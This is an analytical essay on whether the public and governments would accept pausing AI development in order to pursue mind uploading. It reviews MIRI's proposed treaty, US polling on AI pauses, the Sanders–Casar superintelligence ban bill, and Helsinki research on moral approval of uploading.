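# Public and political acceptability of mind uploading as a reason to pause AI

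## What the public would be asked to accept

Mind uploading, which nobody has yet achieved, means reproducing a particular person's brain in software so that the person's mind continues in a computer. For decades it was discussed mainly in science fiction and the philosophy of personal identity, but it has lately entered debates about AI policy. Some people who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI have suggested using the halt to create emulated humans, who would do the work that AI would have done. Even if the technology worked, the plan would need citizens to tolerate the halt, the research and the emulated humans, and governments to maintain the policy through many changes of leadership.

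### Emulation, uploading and scanning

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. Mind uploading means making a whole brain emulation of a person with the aim of continuing that person's mind. An engineer could check the behaviour, at least roughly, by comparing the program with the person. It is harder to tell whether the mind has continued, and some people think an upload would only be a duplicate. Once running, the emulation is called an emulated human. Its operators could copy it and, with enough hardware, run it faster than a biological brain.

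To emulate a brain, researchers need an extremely detailed scan of it. Destructive scanning uses a method that destroys the brain, such as slicing and imaging it, so a volunteer would be dead before the emulation first ran.

The human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which gives the views of six MIT brain researchers. Mapping a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took six years and the work of hundreds of scientists, proofreaders around the world and various AI tools. The McGovern Institute estimates that a map of the mouse brain alone is another 10 to 15 years away, so researchers generally expect a human emulation to take decades at the present pace.

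Mapping a brain is also only part of emulating it. Biologists already have the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on the problem, concludes that wiring alone carries too little information. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal while it behaves. Jeffrey Brown, in the same laboratory, says the field has no consensus on what would count as good enough.

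### What an AI pause would forbid

An AI pause is a legally enforced halt to the development of AI systems beyond a stated level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted one in some detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

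Any AI training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations would be illegal. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Two models released in 2025 exceeded the upper limit, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of roughly four and gpt-oss-120B by a factor of roughly five. Any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips of the H100 class (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

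The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. Over ten years that is a reduction of roughly 59,000 times, so a limit on hardware alone would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers. Inspectors would therefore interview the researchers capable of such work, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. The public could still use existing AI, and developers could still build narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

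Scher and colleagues say the pause could last "decades". The drawbacks they acknowledge include forgone benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some new openings for authoritarian government. They think the pause is worth these drawbacks, but say the political will for it does not yet exist.

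### Where uploading comes in

The best-documented version of the upload proposal appears in two footnotes. In its January *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) announced that it would concentrate on winning an international halt. That left the problem of how a regulator would know when it was safe to start again.

Nate Soares, a senior figure at MIRI, suggested that researchers "stop trying to pursue de novo AGI", meaning human-level general intelligence built from scratch, and "instead pursue human whole-brain emulation or human cognitive enhancement". He argued that the risks would be far lower, that officials would find success easier to recognise, and that humanity could still get many of the near-term benefits of well-behaved AI. Soares and Yudkowsky both think that people should not attempt alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, at their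 present level of intelligence. They would first enhance people, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

Soares is probably right that an official could tell a working emulation from a broken one more easily than a safe superintelligence from one that only looks safe. The volunteer's friends could talk to the emulation, for example, though this would test only its behaviour. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the McGovern Institute researchers, points out that no theory of consciousness is good enough to make any measurement of it trustworthy. The official could therefore certify that the emulation acts like the volunteer, but not that it is conscious.

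Yudkowsky has sketched a more elaborate sequence. All Israel News' *Prominent transhumanist on Artificial General Intelligence*, an opinion piece by an evangelical writer who rejects transhumanism, quotes it second-hand from an interview, probably The Trajectory's January 2025 podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In this sequence, people with augmented intelligence build "a super engineer" and maybe use it to "upload themselves into computers". There they work for another thousand years by their own clock while one to three days pass outside, and they produce a superintelligence that is friendly by design. Taken literally, this means running human minds about 120,000 to 365,000 times faster than normal. This was an interview remark rather than a specification, but it places uploading after both augmentation and some powerful engineering system, and only as a "maybe".

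Both versions of the plan still end with humanity building superintelligence. MIRI wrote that it would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never did. A voter who backs a pause in the hope that superintelligence is never built would be supporting a plan to build it later.

Uploading has since been mostly absent from Yudkowsky and Soares's public case. On the companion website to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Why would making humans smarter help?* presents enhancement as the most promising of several uses for a shutdown, without naming uploading. The reading list in the site's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* covers gene editing, embryo selection and brain-computer interfaces. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post on human intelligence amplification, likewise describes Yudkowsky's main hope as very smart people solving alignment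 during a delay, though it describes such a delay as likely to be unstable.

Uploading is not the stated purpose of the draft law either. The main text by Scher and colleagues does not mention uploading, emulation or enhancement as a goal or among the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Those conditions are a mature alignment field with a record of solved problems, a consensus that its methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. The preamble and first article of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give preventing superintelligence as the aim and do not mention uploading.

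The wording of that treaty could even hinder emulation. Its definition of AI covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which would seem to include an emulated human. Building one might also count as a training run, since the treaty applies that term to any process that optimises an AI's parameters. Ila Fiete, another of the McGovern Institute researchers, describes recent work that uses supervised learning, a standard AI training method, to infer what individual neurons do. The drafters admit that their definition may be too broad, though they were thinking of spellcheckers and image recognition. A government that wanted the pause for the sake of emulation would probably have to add an exemption and defend it to the other signatories.

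### Two reasons for one law

The safety rationale is that governments should pause AI because continuing to develop it is dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its agreement opens with this rationale, claiming that superhuman AI built by present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The upload rationale is that governments should pause AI so that researchers can produce emulated humans first.

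The case for uploading depends on a pause, but people can support a pause without accepting uploading. On the book site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers could not win a race against the AI companies and would need years or decades without one. On the same page, they invite readers who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway and argue later about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised. Other advocates of a halt would use the time differently. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes building many other forms of AI that remain tools under human control. A commenter under MIRI's update on the Effective Altruism Forum, who wants AI paused and morally stigmatised, called uploading many decades away and a poor bet.

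For Soares and Yudkowsky, though, the safety argument for a pause leads to the argument for waiting until people are smarter. If people at their present intelligence cannot solve alignment, a pause on safety grounds cannot meet its condition for ending until somebody gets smarter. But if ordinary researchers could solve it given enough time, as Scher and colleagues leave open, emulated humans are optional. Most of the case for asking the public to wait for emulated humans therefore depends on the premise that present human intelligence is not enough, which citizens have little means of judging.

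### Four kinds of yes

No known poll has asked about the combined proposal. The existing evidence covers only its parts, and it is easy to mistake one kind of answer for another.

Moral approval is a respondent's rating of an act as right or wrong. Willingness to upload is whether respondents say they would have their own minds uploaded. Someone can think uploading is permissible and never want it, as many people do with skydiving. Support for a policy concerns what the state should ban, fund or allow, and a person who finds uploading repugnant might still vote for a pause out of fear of AI. Readiness to bear a policy's burdens for years is different again, because respondents who say they support the policy have not yet had to bear any.

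The McGovern Institute interviews show that opinions on mind uploading can differ from one question to another, although six people from one institute are not a representative sample. Lienkaemper says that she would not be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer, which concerns her willingness to be uploaded. She also calls investing in digital immortality ahead of the Earth's ecosystems impractical and selfish, a view about priorities that someone keen to be uploaded could share. Brown thinks the science could be very valuable but worries that people will hurt themselves by ceding their health or agency to a model that is not really them.

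The proposal also needs different amounts of personal willingness, moral approval and policy support. A first programme could run with a handful of volunteers, so an average willingness close to zero would not stop it. Moral approval needs to be more widespread, because legislators would have to permit what the volunteers do, and strong disapproval from a large minority might be enough to prevent that. The pause needs enough policy support to pass a law and a treaty, and that support has to last as the pause's drawbacks emerge. A survey showing that many people would like to be uploaded would provide almost no evidence about whether they would give up better AI for thirty years to make uploading possible.

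### The demands

The pause on AI is the demand that would affect everyone, and if it were justified by mind uploading, its length would depend on progress in neuroscience. A ten-year delay in mapping the mouse brain, for example, would prolong the pause.

People would also have to accept emulated humans, a new kind of person. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, lists access, consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds as open problems. Somebody would have to decide whether deleting a spare copy is killing, and whether an emulated human may refuse work. That second question would need an answer from the start, because the purpose of the proposal is to have emulated humans work.

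Volunteers would first have to undergo the procedure. If scanning is destructive, the first of them would die without knowing whether the emulation would run, and a democratic state would have to license this. Animals would be scanned before people. Current work uses worms, flies and mice, and researchers in a hurry would presumably want to try an animal with a more human-like brain before they tried a person.

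Last, the public would have to trust the emulated people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the book site that enhanced humans would be safer than AI because they keep the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They call worry about a power grab "entirely reasonable" but think the problem is tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work inside a well-designed institution. They wrote this about modestly enhanced biological humans. An emulated human might keep the emotions, but any outside institution would find it very hard to supervise a group that lives through a thousand years over a long weekend.

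## Public support for pausing AI on safety grounds

Pollsters have measured support for a pause better than support for any other part of the upload proposal, but they have presented the pause as a safety measure. About two thirds of Americans say they support pausing advanced AI until it is safer or better regulated. Polling firms with quite different sponsors have found nearly the same figure. But when one of them offered strict regulation as an alternative, only about a fifth of respondents preferred a temporary ban.

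### The main polls

The poll closest to actual legislation came out on 9 September 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

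Common Dreams reports the poll results but not the exact question. The 68% covers both policies, so nobody can tell how many respondents wanted only the pause or only the ban. Respondents were also probably judging a short description of the bill, because the sponsors did not introduce it until two weeks after the poll came out. Sanders's Senate office called it "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

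Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll of 1,509 adults conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. The firm told respondents that some experts had proposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked whether they supported or opposed the idea. In total, 67% were in favour, though only 36% strongly, while 16% were against and 17% were not sure.

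The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults that ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so at least 37% of the sample must have supported both.

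Other polls have asked only about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the speed was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, with Democrats at 76% and Republicans at 54%. Other firms' results during 2026 range from 57% in a March poll by Blue Rose Research (2026) to 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

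CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans in September as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. The survey questions about the speed of AI development therefore show widespread unease, but they are weak evidence of how many people would support a legal halt.

FLI's sponsorship probably doesn't explain the two-thirds figure. FLI has an obvious interest in a high number, and sponsors can influence a poll by choosing the question or publishing only the results that suit them, but Verasight, which paid for its own survey, found slightly more support than FLI.

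### How the question changes the answer

In early polls, support for a pause depended on the wording of the question. In April 2023 YouGov found 58–61% in favour of the pause called for in the open letter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then put a more neutral version to 2,444 adults. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, whereas one of YouGov's versions had put the number of signatories from technology at more than 1,000. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

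Rethink Priorities suggests that the neutral wording may explain the lower figure. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. One of YouGov's versions included a short opposing argument and still found 60% support. The two firms also used different panels of respondents.

A survey from June 2026 is more informative, because the same 1,007 likely voters answered every version of the question. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours AI safety rules, offered them a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research had proved that such systems would be safe. This is the closest any of these polls comes to describing MIRI's proposed halt. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results:

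| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Most voters preferred a ban to nothing, but they preferred guardrails to a ban by three to one. Support for the ban was only slightly higher among Democrats (26%) than among Republicans (18%). The institute's summary, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes a similar shift over data centres. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards.

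A supporter of the pause could fairly object that the institute described the guardrails as including measures to prevent AI from "evading human control", so respondents may have thought they would get the safety of a ban without the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build such a guardrail for superintelligence, and a voter who came to agree with them might switch to the ban. But politicians who oppose a pause would probably offer guardrails instead and describe them just as favorably. Support in a real campaign would therefore probably start closer to 21% than to 63%.

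Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to statements an interviewer reads out, also inflates some results. In the same June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, while only 21% chose a similar ban over guardrails. Much of the gap must come from having guardrails as an alternative, but the first question also offered a statement that was easy to agree with. The survey's three agree-or-disagree items all scored between 82% and 86%, higher than any of its forced choices.

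*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the survey Bryson Gillette ran for FLI, contains a clearer sign that people will support almost any policy when asked about each one separately. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but the most popular approach was heavily regulated development. Since both policies had at least 52% support, some of these respondents must have backed both.

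Many respondents also had no settled opinion. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Only 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that, because the subject is so unfamiliar, answers might be "pseudo-opinions" formed on the spot when people are asked.

Low public familiarity with AI is less of a problem now. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 78% of adults surveyed in February and March had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. But people can follow the news about AI without thinking about a pause. Opinion has recently shifted most sharply on data centres. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to building them nearby reached 61%, up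 12 points since spring, while broader views of AI stayed about the same.

Firm support for a pause is probably well below two thirds. The relevant figures come from different questions, so they do not measure one group: 36% strongly in favour (Verasight), 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed (FLI), and the 21% who chose a ban over guardrails. They suggest that somewhere between a fifth and a third of the public is committed to a pause, and that a much larger group would accept one if offered no milder option.

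### The missing price

Verasight, FLI and the AI Policy Institute described pauses that would end after stronger regulation or once somebody had shown the systems to be safe, without giving a number of years. The 2023 letter that Rethink Priorities asked about called for a pause of at least six months. A halt like MIRI's, or one that waited for emulated humans, could last decades, and respondents who pictured a six-month pause have not agreed to one that long.

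The pause questions did not mention anything respondents might personally lose from a pause either. In FLI's survey, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks. It would be useful to know how many of the same people would support a pause that delayed those cures by twenty years.

A few polls have offered a mild trade-off between caution and speed. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development of AI to manage its risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Both cautious options allow progress to continue,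 so these majorities accepted a delay rather than a halt.

Competition with other countries could be the drawback that most reduces public support for a pause. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71% of voters prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage over giving developers freedom to innovate, while 17% chose the latter. The question did not mention a pause, but a politician could easily tell those voters that pausing American AI would give the advantage away.

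There is better evidence that support for ordinary regulation can withstand counterarguments. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) found respondents receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties still favoured five regulatory proposals then before Congress. Nobody appears to have tested support for a decades-long halt in the same way.

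### Why people want a pause

FLI also asked respondents to rate several reasons for not developing "superhuman" AI, which it described as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. FLI's summary names "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons. The ratings in Bryson Gillette's report are so close together that the order means little:

| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | Share calling it a good reason | Among people who know most about AI | Among people who know least |
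|---|---|---|---|
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Possible human extinction | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Power concentrating in whoever creates the AI | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| AI improving itself beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.2 points, so the first five reasons are practically tied. Respondents also rated a list that FLI supplied, after reading FLI's description of the technology. They might have named quite different reasons if an interviewer had simply asked what worried them.

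Supporters of the upload rationale could answer worries about control and extinction by saying that emulated humans would have human values. That answer does little to address the other worries, because emulated humans who could be copied and run at high speed might still replace everyone else's decision-making, concentrate power in whoever owned the computers, and transform human society about as thoroughly as AI would. Voters who want a pause because of those worries have little reason to welcome uploading after it.

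The item closest to uploading in FLI's survey is "expanding human capabilities and consciousness", one of six possible benefits of superhuman AI. It was the least popular of the six, but 53% called it a good reason to develop the technology and 23% called it a bad one. Respondents were rating AI, and may well have imagined something less drastic than uploading.

About twice as many Americans see a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65%) as see a high risk of human extinction (33%), according to an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The AP-NORC survey found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and roughly the same share wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

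In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told an interviewer that his main concern was losing his job. A pause might protect his job for some years, but he would presumably be no happier about losing it to an emulated truck driver afterward. We can therefore learn very little about his view of pausing AI to allow time for mind uploading from polls that count him as a supporter of slower AI.

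### Congress, the White House and the companies

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also halt development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill would require the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence.

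People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The bill fits the upload proposal badly. Its temporary pause could end as soon as the department finished its work, perhaps decades before anyone could emulate a human brain. The permanent ban would last long enough, but Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, so a later Congress would have to repeal the ban.

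Like MIRI's draft treaty, the ban might cover emulated humans, though its sponsors were almost certainly not thinking of them. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A successful emulation would match human performance by design. The press release's narrower definition requires the system to exceed human performance across most domains, but a sped-up emulation might meet that one too. If a court counted emulations as AI, running one could be a serious crime. The new department, which would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, might then have to oversee deleting someone who remembered being a human volunteer.

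The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors want it to be a top priority if Democrats win both chambers in the November midterms. President Trump could still veto it. The day before the bill appeared, he said of AI at the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

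Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argues that a slowdown would help China. In late September he met several technology executives and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. After the October poll, the spokeswoman Liz Huston said Trump was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers, according to the Czech news report *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* (iDNES.cz).

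Trump's handling of AI is unpopular, but it is not clear that voters will punish his party for it. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% of adults approved of his handling and 67% disapproved. Annenberg found that even among Republicans, 53% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet when AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted. A candidate who promised a pause could benefit from this discontent, but would also have to persuade many people who do not expect politicians to manage AI competently.

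Some people who build AI are more open to a halt than the president is. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the bill, though Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. AI company leaders have been more conditional in their support. Sanders's Senate office lists several of their statements in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, which is about an earlier bill. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" a slowdown if other countries joined in.

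Making these statements carries little risk while nobody else is pausing. They also concern a pause or slowdown in general and don't mention waiting for emulated humans. An American law could meet Hassabis's condition for American companies, but meeting it for other countries would require something like MIRI's treaty, which the Sanders–Casar bill only instructs the government to seek.

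## How people judge the act of uploading a mind

None of the pause polls asked about uploading. Almost everything known about how ordinary people judge it comes from one research group at the University of Helsinki, led by the cognitive scientist Michael Laakasuo. In three papers published since 2018, the group studied five samples totaling 1,959 people. Each person read a short story about a scientist who uploads himself and rated what he did.

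On average, respondents in the largest sample were mildly favourable towards uploading. People with strong purity concerns and people easily disgusted by sex disapproved more, while science fiction fans approved more. But respondents were rating one man's private decision, so it is hard to infer how they would view a government programme.

### The story and the questions

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) takes the outline of its story from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines, which travel to his brain and replace his neurons one at a time, while a computer receives a copy of what each neuron did. When the machines have finished, they shut down, the scientist's body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer.

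The researchers chose a method that destroys the brain so that two people couldn't both claim to be the scientist. But this choice also removed one of the main reasons for thinking that an upload is only a duplicate. Because the story describes the scientist waking up, a respondent who doubted that he had survived would have had to disbelieve the story.

Respondents then answered nine or ten questions on seven-point scales. Some were about morality, such as how immoral the scientist's actions were. Others were closer to policy, such as the American version's statement "What the scientist did should be illegal" and another about whether scientists who make this kind of progress should be rewarded. The researchers averaged the answers into a single score, which was statistically reasonable because people who answered one question favourably tended to answer the rest the same way. However, that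 score cannot distinguish people who thought the act was wrong from people who wanted to ban it.

The 2018 paper used four samples:

- 268 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks
- 160 visitors to a large public library in Espoo, a city next to Helsinki
- 221 more visitors to the same library
- 303 Finnish university students, contacted by email through student associations

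None of these samples represents a national population. The library visitors were people who had walked up to a desk advertising psychological research, and nearly three quarters of the students were women. Laakasuo and his colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers were probably more curious and open-minded than average. That would presumably raise approval, but it would not necessarily distort differences between groups, such as science fiction fans and everyone else.

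### Changing the story

In the first library study, the researchers randomly gave people one of four versions of the story, in which the scientist uploaded his mind to a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers thought people might be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee, which are more humanlike, but approval did not differ significantly between the versions (F(3, 156) = 1.45).

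The researchers' conclusion that people object to the transfer itself and do not care where the mind ends up is too strong. Only about 40 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between destinations. Still, it would probably have detected a large one, such as people thinking it far worse to become a chimpanzee than a computer program.

In the second library study, the scientist swallowed a capsule instead, in case the needle had been putting people off. The researchers also varied whether his heart kept beating after his brain activity stopped, and whether participants read about how he felt after the transfer. Neither detail made a significant difference, this time with about 110 people on each side of each comparison.

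The researchers say in their abstract that they ruled out the possibility that it matters whether the person's body physically dies. But the scientist's brain stopped in every version, so they had only compared a brain-dead man whose heart was beating with a man who was dead by any standard. Nobody read a version in which the scientist was still alive and well in his own body afterwards. We therefore don't know how many people would object to uploading because it kills the volunteer, which is what a legislator would most want to know before licensing destructive scanning.

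### Purity, disgust and science fiction

Differences between the respondents turned out to matter more than differences between the stories. The researchers used multiple regression, which estimates how approval varies with one trait while holding the other measured traits constant. Three traits stood out:

- **Purity concern** is the tendency to judge acts by whether they degrade or defile something. The questionnaire measured it with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue".
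- **Sexual disgust** is how disgusting people find things like overhearing two strangers having sex.
- **Interest in science fiction** covers statements such as "I consider myself a major consumer of science fiction".

The table shows how much approval changed, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point on these traits. The American survey measured disapproval, so its signs are reversed to match the others.

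| Sample | Purity concern | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction | Variation explained by the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (268) | −0.25 | not reported | +0.10 | 20% |
| Library visitors, first study (160) | −0.27 | not measured | +0.24 | 31% |
| Library visitors, second study (221) | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 | 32% |
| Finnish students (303) | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 | 9% |

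For example, an American who scored 6 on purity would be expected to rate the scientist one point lower than an otherwise similar American who scored 2, a noticeable but not huge difference. Even the best models left about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The 9% for students may be slightly wrong, because the researchers report identical statistics for two different models, and at least one set is probably a copying error.

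The purity and science fiction results are the most reliable in the paper, since they appeared in all four samples and in two quite different countries. Their causes are less clear. Reading science fiction might make uploading seem more normal, in which case approval could rise as the idea becomes familiar. But people who already like strange technology are more likely to read science fiction, and a regression on a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

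Religious people disapproved more in both countries, but the reasons seem to differ. Among Americans, religiosity predicted disapproval even after the researchers accounted for purity concern (0.11 points for each point of religiosity). In the first Finnish library study, the effect disappeared once they accounted for people's moral views, especially on purity and authority. The researchers think the results differ because Finland is much more secular. They may be right, but the Finnish result rests on 160 people. Visitors in the second library study also answered the religiosity questions, but the published regressions leave out their answers.

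The researchers found no reliable link between approval and education, income, broad personality traits or skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Fear of germs had no effect either, so disapproval doesn't seem to be a reaction to the idea of foreign objects in the bloodstream. Americans who enjoyed analytical thinking approved more, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for purity.

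Because the researchers tested so many traits, some of the links could be accidental. They describe the work as purely exploratory and calculate that an analysis with 12 variables has about a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. They dismissed links with fairness, respect for authority and concern about harm because these did not recur consistently.

Concern about harm may have been dismissed too quickly. In both library studies, people who cared more about preventing harm disapproved more of uploading, though this was not true among the Americans or the students. If the effect is real, it would matter to anyone trying to win support for uploading, because good safety evidence might persuade people who worry that the volunteer will suffer but probably not those who think uploading defiles a human being.

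### Why sexual disgust?

People who dislike overhearing strangers having sex also tend to dislike the idea of a scientist uploading their mind to a computer. In 2018, Laakasuo and colleagues suggested that both might feel like treating a person as an object, but they did not test this. In an interview reported in Dolan's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo said that his group kept finding the same link but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

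Despite the link, participants reported little disgust at uploading on average. Asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very), the Americans gave an average rating of 2.9 and participants in the second library study gave 2.7. A politician who condemned uploading as repugnant, as the bioethicist Leon Kass has done, would therefore find that many voters did not share the feeling. But the answers varied quite widely, so a minority may have felt strong disgust. The story also described an unusually clean procedure, and people might well react differently to a technician cutting a brain into thin slices.

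### The suicide result is probably backwards

The paper claims that people who condemn suicide are more likely to approve of uploading, though the researchers had expected the opposite. They took this as evidence that people don't see uploading as a kind of suicide, but more as a way to extend life.

However, the paper's description of its suicide questionnaire contradicts this claim. Respondents rated how far they agreed with four statements that each expressed acceptance of suicide, such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". According to the method section, higher scores "indicate higher approval of suicide". In the regression, approval of uploading was 0.15 points higher for each additional point on the suicide scale. If the method section is correct, people who accept suicide approve of uploading more, and the abstract has the result backwards.

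The researchers may have reversed the scores before running the regression and described them wrongly in the method section. The variable's label in the results, short for "suicide condemnation", fits that explanation, but the numbers fit it less well. When the researchers added purity and the other moral traits to the regression, the suicide coefficient fell from 0.15 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

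Earlier research that the paper cites found that people with strong purity concerns tend to condemn suicide, and they also tend to condemn uploading. If high scores meant condemning suicide, purity would have been hiding part of the supposed link between condemning suicide and approving of uploading, so accounting for purity should have made the link stronger. Instead the link became weaker, as we would expect if high scores meant accepting suicide, because people with weak purity concerns would tend to accept both suicide and uploading. The other moral traits in the regression could complicate this, but the abstract is probably wrong.

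The Helsinki group has since described the result inconsistently. Their 2021 paper repeats the claim from the abstract. In 2023 they suggested that believers in an afterlife might disapprove of uploading because they see it as a kind of suicide, and this suggestion fits the method section better than the abstract's claim does.

If the result is backwards, the 2018 paper provides no good evidence that the public sees uploading as life extension rather than suicide. Its finding that people more anxious about death approved of uploading more is weak support, because this effect also lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for sexual disgust. People who support a right to die might be more receptive to advocates of uploading than people who fear death are, though the evidence for that is also weak.

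### Manipulative people and utilitarians

The group's next study, *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), was larger, surveying 1,007 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The researchers wanted to test a worry from AI safety research that uploading might appeal most to callous people who would use it to gain power over others.

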